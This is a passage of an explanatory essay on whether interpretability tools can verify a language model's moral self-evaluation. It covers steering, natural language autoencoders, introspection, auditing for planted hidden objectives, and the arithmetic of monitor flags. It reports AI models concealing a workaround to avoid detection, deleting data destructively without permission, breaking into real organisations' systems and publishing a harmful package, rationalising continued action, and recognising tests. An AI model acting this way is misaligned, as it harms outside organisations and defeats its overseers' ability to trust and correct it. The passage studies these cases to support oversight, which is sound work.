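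In another experiment, the researchers cut off real transcripts just before the model did something destructive without permission, such as deleting data, and let it continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Stopping to think seems to have held the model back by making the risks more prominent.

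These results show that some of the model's internal states affect whether it misbehaves, which is part of what the fourth grade of moral self-evaluation requires. But they come from early versions of the model, and the researchers found that the effects of individual features often changed as training went on. Anthropic's account of the emptied files also includes no steering test of the guilt feature, so the model might have done the same thing even if that feature had been inactive.

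### Turning an activation into a sentence

Some of the evidence in these episodes came from sentences describing the model's activations, rather than from features. During the self-erasing workaround, for example, one half of a natural language autoencoder described the model's activation as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described the method in full that May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

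If the verbaliser V writes a text z about an activation h, and the reconstructor R has to rebuild h from z alone, training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the smaller this error is, while the reconstructor's weights move directly in the direction that reduces it.

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. A copy writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began by fine-tuning both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. After this stage, the rebuilt activations captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals. The main training raised this to between 60% and 80%. A penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable language.

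A small reconstruction error shows that this particular reconstructor can rebuild much of the activation from the text, but the text may still be false. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the assistant feels guilty" whenever the model is working around a missing tool, and the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence into the activation for a missing tool. The error would be zero even though the sentence was false. The text can also leave out something important when the error is small. A moral verdict could determine what the model does while contributing very little to the size of its activations, so training would do little to make the verbaliser mention it.

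Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their objective allowed false or even unreadable text, and they checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They looked for a private code between the two networks by rewording the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words ordinarily mean.
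- They tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should carry. Performance improved during training, though on one test it rose only from 83% to 86%.
- They deleted individual claims. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.
- They edited descriptions and turned the edits into steering vectors. When they replaced a rabbit with a mouse in the description of a half-finished rhyme, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

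Another edit is better evidence that the descriptions can capture what drives a choice. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a clue that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, which made odd answers much more common. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

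However, training did not make false claims in the descriptions any rarer. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no such check for a sentence like "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth", which the tool produced in the database episode. They tested descriptions of test awareness indirectly, by making scenarios more or less like tests, and the descriptions changed accordingly. That result does not validate descriptions of guilt, but researchers could test those the same way, by making an act more or less wrong and keeping everything else the same.

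The timing of a description can also help show whether a model planned to deceive. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. Its activations yielded descriptions involving deception, but only at the word where it gave the answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A different method confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mainly on that result.

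### The break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had often written that everything they could reach was a simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised this view. The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

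In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. In people, motivated reasoning means that wanting to reach a conclusion affects how they weigh the evidence. The September assessment calls the problem "biased reasoning" and defines it as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying the model's own actions. The newer term is probably better, since researchers can observe that a model interprets evidence one-sidedly without knowing whether it has anything like a wish.

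The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the incident its reasoning clearly recognised a sign that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

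The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in about 15%. It admitted possible harm more often in what the researchers called a private note, at 27% compared with 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

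Clearer evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. When it was about to commit to the plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with better evidence. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

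In a different kind of failure, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and altered user records. When researchers asked during the attack whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's working system, it always answered that it had none. Its behaviour followed the same pattern. Evidence that the company was real barely reduced how often the model engaged the company's system, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

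Opus 4.7 therefore responded to a morally relevant fact, whether it had permission, but the question came up unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. The bank's equivalent would be a model that corrects an unfair ranking as soon as somebody mentions unfairness but almost never checks for it unprompted.

An internal research model broke into outsiders' systems after concluding that it was inside a replica of the internet, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This is the most encouraging case in the assessment, but when the researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the name was fictitious, but it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

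Researchers also used the natural language autoencoders on these transcripts. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real. When the model claimed afterwards that its actions were harmless, the descriptions showed repeated signs of rationalisation in 4% of its answers, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic regards this as weak evidence, partly because the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may just summarise the text.

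In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. It is hard to say how much this improvement means, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

### Can a model report its own states?

The simplest way to find out whether a model represents its own action as wrong would be to ask it, but this works only if the model has some access to its internal states. When Opus 4.7 conceded that it had no permission, it may only have inferred this from the transcript, as any other reader would.

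In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have access to their own internal states. He added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The transcript contained no clue, so the model could answer correctly only by using its internal state. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

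Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to moral self-evaluation. He placed an unsuitable word in the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the word's vector to the activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. To some extent, then, the model judged its output by comparing it with an earlier internal state. Someone who can alter that state can therefore also alter the model's account of what it meant to do.

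Later results have been mixed. Ely Hahami and colleagues also got a success rate of 20% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but performance collapsed when they asked similar questions in a different form. The model was better at judging how strong an injected vector was, with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It could often tell how much its activations had changed, but was much less reliable about what the change represented, which is what a regulator would mostly want to know.

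In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the representations that a model can put into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that their Jacobian lens measures how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) If an activation tends to make the word "France" more likely later, the lens labels it "France", even if the model never writes the word.

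The researchers call these representations the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still chatted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. J-space representations are also smaller than the model's other representations, so it is more plausible that a natural language autoencoder could reconstruct most of an activation and miss a part that matters.

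The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss how far the comparison goes. It is useful for an auditor to distinguish states that a model can report from states that it cannot. The model could mention and reason with a verdict in the J-space, but asking it about a verdict elsewhere could be useless, even though that verdict might still affect the ranking.

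### Three readings of the guilt feature

Three explanations would fit an active guilt feature. The model may have judged its own act to be wrong. It may have predicted how a text would describe the act, because it was trained on many stories in which people who do such things feel guilty. Or the feature may be mislabeled and represent something else, such as making do without the right tool.

A mistaken label is a serious possibility for the emptied files, since the user had wanted the files gone and the model had only improvised. The main evidence against a mistake is that the search picked out unusually strong activations, where a label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly should be most reliable. A mistake is less likely in the cover-up episodes, because several features matched both the verbaliser's descriptions and the model's own words. The model had called its workaround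 "sneaky" and written that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features and the descriptions come from the same activations, so they are not fully independent, but together with the model's words they are fairly good evidence that the model represented what it was doing as concealment.

It is much harder to tell whether a model is judging its own action or only making a prediction. Either would explain why the cheating features became active only when the answer appeared, and why strengthening the unsafe-code feature led to refusals. The Jacobian lens wouldn't settle the question, since it finds what the model is inclined to say, whether or not the model also judges it to be true.

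An experiment could separate the three explanations by making them disagree. Suppose that a language model ranks the bank's applicants and has a feature labelled "guilt". The researchers suspect that this feature might really represent improvising without a tool. They could compare its activation in three situations:

| Situation | If it is a verdict | If it is a prediction | If it is really about missing tools |
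|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes an unfair ranking in a bank whose manuals praise such rankings | High | Low | Low |
| The model writes a fair ranking in the role of a clerk who apologises for everything | Low | High | Low |
| The model writes a fair ranking after a tool fails and it has to improvise | Low | Low | High |

The researchers would then remove the feature while the model wrote unfair rankings. If the model objected less often or discriminated more, that would show the feature had been restraining it. They should also show the model the same rankings and say that another system wrote them, because a feature that is active only when the model judges other systems' unfairness is no use for self-evaluation.

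Predicting how readers would judge a ranking might be good enough in ordinary cases. If a model predicts that they would condemn the ranking and changes it for that reason, the woman from the minority district still gets a fairer result. The difference matters most in the first row of the table. A bank that has discriminated for decades will have plenty of documents that describe the practice as prudent, and a model that only predicts how such documents would describe its ranking will not flag the ranking as wrong.

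Even if the model did register that an action was wrong, it might not stop. During the search for credentials, features for persisting after failure were active alongside those for risk, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the danger. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that its target might be real and carried on. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest text in its context, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own activity.

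If the regulator finds that a feature for unfairness is active while the bank's model writes a ranking, she has good reason to have a person check that ranking before anyone uses it, but no reason yet to expect the model to correct it.

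## What would interpretability have to show to support moral oversight?

Before letting a hospital or bank rely on a model to check itself, an auditor would have to know what the model's moral features represent, whether its output depends on them, and whether the answers will be the same next month.

### Six conditions

The six conditions in the table would together justify relying on a model's moral self-evaluation. The list combines ideas from several works, none of which proposes all six. Changing one detail at a time comes from the roadmap by Julia Haas and colleagues, the demand for causal evidence comes from the "mechanistic alignment" criterion, and retraining a copy comes from Stephen Casper and colleagues' account of white-box audits. Other parts respond to three problems with explanations of AI systems that Vijayaraghavan and Badea take from David Watson: it is often unclear what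 an explanation is about, researchers need to know how often explanations are wrong or inconsistent, and explanations can change over time.

| Condition | Error it rules out |
|---|---|
| The model represents a verdict on its own output | Mistaking a topic, or a judgement of somebody else, for self-evaluation |
| The verdict follows morally relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones | Mistaking a response to wording for a response to the facts |
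| Changing the verdict changes the output | Relying on information that the model carries but does not use |
| No other route to the output bypasses the verdict | Assuming that a verdict with some influence has full control |
| The verdict works the same way in unfamiliar situations | Trusting results that hold only in tests |
| It survives further training | Trusting results about a version that nobody uses any more |

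Suppose a hospital has more patients than intensive-care beds during an epidemic, and a language model recommends who should get the next free bed. The hospital's policy is to choose the patient whose chance of survival would improve most. A deaf man and a hearing woman would benefit equally, but the model keeps ranking him lower because doctors wrote more pessimistic notes about deaf patients in the records it learned from. An auditor has found a feature in the model that seems to represent "this recommendation is unjust".

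To test whether the feature is a verdict, she collects recommendations that the model wrote, half of them unjust by the hospital's policy, with deafness mentioned equally often in both halves. If it is a verdict, the feature should be strong in the unjust half and weak in the other. She then presents the same recommendations as the work of another hospital's software, to test whether the model judges its own work more leniently. She also checks when the verdict appears, because one that appears after the model has written the patient's name can't have influenced the choice, although it might still prompt a correction.

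Next she edits the files, one fact at a time. If she replaces the man's deafness with advanced heart failure, which does reduce how much he would gain from the bed, the feature should weaken. If she changes his name or reorders the notes, it should stay the same. She needs both kinds of edit, because a feature that never changed would pass every test with an irrelevant edit. If the feature weakens in 180 of 200 relevant edits and stays the same in 190 of 200 irrelevant ones, the error rates are 10% and 5%. She should also calculate these rates separately for deaf patients, elderly patients and other groups, because they could be low overall but high for a small group.

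Steering can test whether the model uses the verdict. Weakening the feature should make unjust recommendations more common and strengthening it should make them rarer, while a random change of the same size should do neither. A negative result is hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how models plan rhymes, they replaced the activation that seemed to hold the plan in Claude Opus 4.6, and the rhyme stayed the same. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they intervened at the layer that earlier research had linked to planning. An auditor who intervenes at the wrong layer could easily conclude that an important feature does nothing.

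A verdict can influence the output without controlling it. Suppose the model makes 400 unjust recommendations in 1,000 difficult cases, and the number falls to 100 when the auditor holds the feature at its strongest. In those 100 cases, the model made an unjust recommendation despite the verdict. Perhaps an early layer lowers a patient's estimated survival because of deafness, and the ranking uses that estimate directly.

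Even if the number fell to zero, she would know only that none of her cases had used another route. Somebody might have planted a backdoor, a trigger such as a rare phrase that makes the model misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their method of describing activations might miss such a trigger because the model may be unable to put it into words. To rule out every other route, she would need a nearly complete account of how the network produces its recommendations.

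So far she has used only test cases, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter. She should therefore set aside some unfamiliar files, such as those from a children's ward or about a disease that appeared after the model was trained, and repeat the tests on them.

The model may also recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found signs of this in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. More realistic tests tended to reduce these signs, so the auditor could rewrite her files to look more like ordinary hospital work.

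Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their estimates of how often each would misbehave were inaccurate.

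Finally, the hospital may fine-tune the model on its own records, and the developer will release new versions. Training could move the feature to a new direction, in which case the auditor's old probe would no longer detect it. Training could also leave the feature in place while the model stops acting on it. Similarly, a model that researchers fine-tuned on risky financial data became less honest although its honesty direction had not moved. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor can fine-tune a copy, fit a new probe and repeat the steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their tool transfer well between versions of a model, but did not study this carefully. The hardest case is when a developer rewards the model for keeping the feature's activation low. Like penalties on written reasoning, this may hide the problem without fixing it, so developers should not use the feature as a training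 signal if auditors will rely on it.

A hospital that only wants a warning system needs less evidence. If the feature reliably accompanies unjust recommendations, including in unfamiliar cases and after each update, it is useful even if it has no effect on what the model recommends, because a doctor can act on the warning. The causal conditions are essential when the hospital wants the model itself to withhold unjust recommendations.

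### How much interpretability does a system need?

Not every system needs to meet such a demanding standard. Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose a "minimum level of interpretability" that depends on what kind of moral agent somebody is building. They arrange the levels roughly by how hard they are to achieve:

- a black box with no explanation
- a black box with explanations composed afterwards
- algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns, which they treat in practice as rules or probabilistic limits on its behaviour
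- decomposability, an intuitive step-by-step explanation of each major decision

The minimum depends on where the agent gets its moral principles, on its scale, and on whether it has one purpose or many. Scale matters because an agent with more power to affect the world can do more damage. Vijayaraghavan and Badea give the example of a program that picks out positive news stories. Somebody who writes it for her own use may need no transparency at all, but if she sells it to the public, it could contribute to echo chambers and polarisation. Their main recommendations are these:

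| Kind of agent | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box | Consistent explanations or sequences of decisions across important subgroups of the population |
| Single purpose | Guarantees about behaviour, such as logical rules or probabilistic limits |
| General purpose | The same guarantees, plus explanations of the agent's steps as it works |
| Many cooperating agents | Limits on each agent, combined into limits on the whole group |
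| Several kinds of user | Explanations suited to each, in algorithmic form and in text |

They also advise against agents that learn morality only from their environment, since these are more likely to pick up bad principles. They prefer agents that start from a moral framework or combine one with learning. They want developers to keep the moral objective as separate as possible from the performance objective.

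If the hospital allocated its beds with a simple scoring formula, a guarantee that deafness never lowers a patient's score might be enough. A language model that reads free text and answers to doctors, managers and patients' families would need nearly everything in the table.

These recommendations rest on arguments and a literature review, without an experiment comparing agents at different levels. Vijayaraghavan and Badea call them general safety rules based on limited evidence and expect them to change. They had to extrapolate from language models to large moral agents because nobody had directly studied algorithmic transparency in such agents, and attempts to reverse-engineer networks had succeeded only on toy models.

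The principle that more powerful systems need more scrutiny is sensible regardless of the details. The advice on general-purpose agents has held up less well, because its main example of a step-by-step explanation is a language model's chain of thought, which is often unfaithful. The bed adviser could therefore reach the minimum level by writing a clear explanation that had little to do with its ranking. A regulator who adopts these levels should also require evidence that the explanations are faithful.

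### Can auditors find a problem that somebody planted?

In a real audit, nobody can tell the auditor whether she missed something. Researchers therefore plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors who have not been told about it can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's answers, and developers often use one in training. The model's training texts included documents about an invented study, supposedly from Oxford, that had found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but another was a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them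 and to conceal why.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the earlier game, and the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. The researchers varied the auditor's tools between runs. An audit succeeded if the report established that the target knew its odd preferences were a documented flaw of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports using criteria that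 the researchers had adjusted until its marks matched their own on 22 reports.

Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without any training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, the target added chocolate, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. In earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the data did not include the invented study.

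This is a large improvement on the baseline, but at least 85% of the audits failed. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would have a 75% chance of including a correct one, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. The auditor would then have to recognise the correct report. The agents' task was to find the cause of the target's misalignment, so the success rate does not measure how often they would report a problem in a model that had none.

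The tool also worked only at the right depth in the network. Its descriptions mentioned reward models when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle, but only particular habits when they trained it on a layer two thirds of the way through. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, but an auditor of a new model would not. Auditors who could search all the training data also did worse than those who could search only the early training texts, because they mostly looked for the cause in the later stages.

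Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. A moral audit could well be harder, because the target in the game was trained on documents that plainly described its objective. There may be no written description of the bed adviser's habit of treating deafness as a sign of poor prospects. That habit might also be the combined effect of many small influences, with no single idea that could be described in English.

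Outside auditors rarely get as much access as the successful teams had. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based the review solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because the company has announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more information. This kind of review can find gaps in a company's argument, but reading a report cannot test any of the six conditions.

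### What is a flag worth?

Suppose that the auditor's feature passes enough tests for the hospital to use it as a monitor. It catches 99% of unjust recommendations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one recommendation in 10,000 is unjust, a million recommendations would divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
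| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1%. As with the harm classifier behind "do no harm", false alarms outnumber correct ones, but here the imbalance is far greater because injustice is so rare. In general, if r is the share of recommendations that are unjust, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of acceptable ones that it wrongly flags, then

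share of flags that are correct = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

When unjust recommendations are very rare, catching more of them hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 1 in 10,000 recommendations is unjust and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the just ones. Even if it caught every unjust recommendation, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

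A flag is still useful for deciding where to look. It raises the chance that a recommendation is unjust from 0.01% to about 1%. If a doctor needs five minutes for each file, she can check all the flagged ones in about 840 hours, whereas checking the full million would take more than 83,000. But the hospital should not let the monitor block recommendations automatically, because it would hold up 101 acceptable ones for every unjust one it stopped, and delays in intensive care can kill people. A single flag is also far too weak as evidence to show that the model, or anyone who used it, has discriminated.

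The same monitor's flags are more often correct where injustice is more common. If one in 100 recommendations about deaf patients is unjust, half of the flags on their files will be correct. The auditor should therefore compare how often the monitor flags different groups of patients. If one group has unusually many flags, there may be a real problem, or the monitor may make more mistakes about that group. A doctor's review of a sample would show which.

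A second monitor can also help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates and examined only the flagged files, it would keep 98 unjust recommendations and about 100 acceptable ones, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. If both monitors read the same feature, they would mostly make the same mistakes, and the second would add very little.

Checking in stages also saves computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation. The hospital could run a probe on every recommendation, use the autoencoder on those the probe flags, and leave the decision to a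 doctor.

Anthropic searched its records in a similar way after its models broke into real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts, which looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. These figures show how much material a broad first check can leave for the next one. They don't measure how accurate a moral monitor would be, because the first pass searched text for internet addresses, not activations for signs of wrongdoing.

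An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Even an accurate monitor can't flag problems in outputs it isn't given. The hospital would also need known cases of injustice to establish the 99% figure in the example, and it may have too few to measure it well.

### Complete explanations or useful tools?

The number of the six conditions that researchers can expect to establish depends partly on how much of a network they can understand. For decades, most people assumed that neural networks would remain black boxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all their pieces. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, says that in almost all cases developers still don't understand the mechanisms behind what their systems have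 learned to do.

Two prominent research teams have since given this aim less priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes this as working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and choosing those where the team has an advantage. To explain the change, the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a project on models that recognise when they are being tested. It reports that aiming for near-complete understanding was useless in that project, but subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked.

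Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

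One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that recent incidents need investigating, and investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

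Other researchers still want the full explanation. Michael Hanna works on circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task, and regards them as a robust and growing way to study causes inside models. But he acknowledges that finding the components does not explain what each of them represents. In the hospital's model, a circuit might show that a dozen attention heads determine the ranking, but not whether they carry information about the patient's chance of survival or about his deafness. Hanna proposes building circuits out of features, which researchers can interpret more easily than whole components.

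The pragmatic teams have a strong case for most of the conditions. Contrasting pairs of prompts, probes and steering can show that a model represents a verdict and that the verdict affects the output, and auditors can repeat these tests on new cases and new versions. A hospital that uses a model today cannot wait for a theory of the whole network. But these methods cannot rule out that the model sometimes bypasses the verdict, because they only examine the routes that somebody thought to test. Without a complete explanation, auditors have to rely on statistical evidence, such as a long series of difficult cases in which no output bypassed the verdict. That might be enough for a system that only advises doctors, but it is much less reassuring for one that assigns beds without them.

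### Which moral standard should the auditor apply?

A complete explanation of the model's ranking would not show whether the reason for it was a good one, just as proof that a postcode lowered a loan applicant's score does not show whether the postcode was a good reason to lower it. Suppose two people need the one free bed. The bed would raise a 35-year-old woman's chance of survival from 10% to 40%, and she could expect to live another 40 years if she survived. It would raise a 75-year-old man's chance from 30% to 80%, and he could expect to live another 10 years.

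| Standard | Calculation | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 30 percentage points for her, 50 for him | The man |
| Save the most years of life | 0.3 × 40 = 12 years for her, 0.5 × 10 = 5 for him | The woman |
| Help the person in most danger | 10% survival without the bed for her, 30% for him | The woman |
| Give everyone an equal chance | A lottery | Either |

A hospital's policy might be to choose the patient whose chance of survival would improve most. If an auditor traces the model's calculation and finds that it multiplied each patient's improvement by the years he or she could expect to live, she knows that the model departed from the policy, but not whether the policy or the model's rule is morally better.

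The choice of standard also affects the tests. If she changes the man's age to 35 and the model moves him up the list, it has responded to a fact that is relevant under the life-years standard but irrelevant under a lottery. The same model, with the same activations, could therefore pass or fail depending on the standard.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea recognise this difficulty in their own proposal. Somebody has to select an agent's built-in principles, and several decisions may be acceptable in one situation. The hospital's written policy also needs interpreting, as "do no harm" did. "Improve most" could mean the largest proportional increase in a patient's chance instead of the largest absolute increase. The woman's chance would quadruple, while the man's would rise less than threefold, so on this reading the policy favours her.

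The practical solution is for the hospital to state its standard before the audit, with enough worked examples to show what the words mean. The auditor can then report whether the model follows the standard, and doctors, patients, courts and the public can decide whether the hospital should have adopted it. If she expects disagreement, she can run the tests under several standards and report which findings depend on the standard used.

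The model's treatment of the deaf man calls for the same caution, even though none of the four standards in the table counts deafness against him. Some health planners compare treatments by quality-adjusted years of life, and if they rate a year with deafness as worth less than a year without it, their standard would rank him lower too. Many people consider this unjust, and the auditor may well agree. She should state that judgement openly in her report, so that readers can distinguish it from what she measured.
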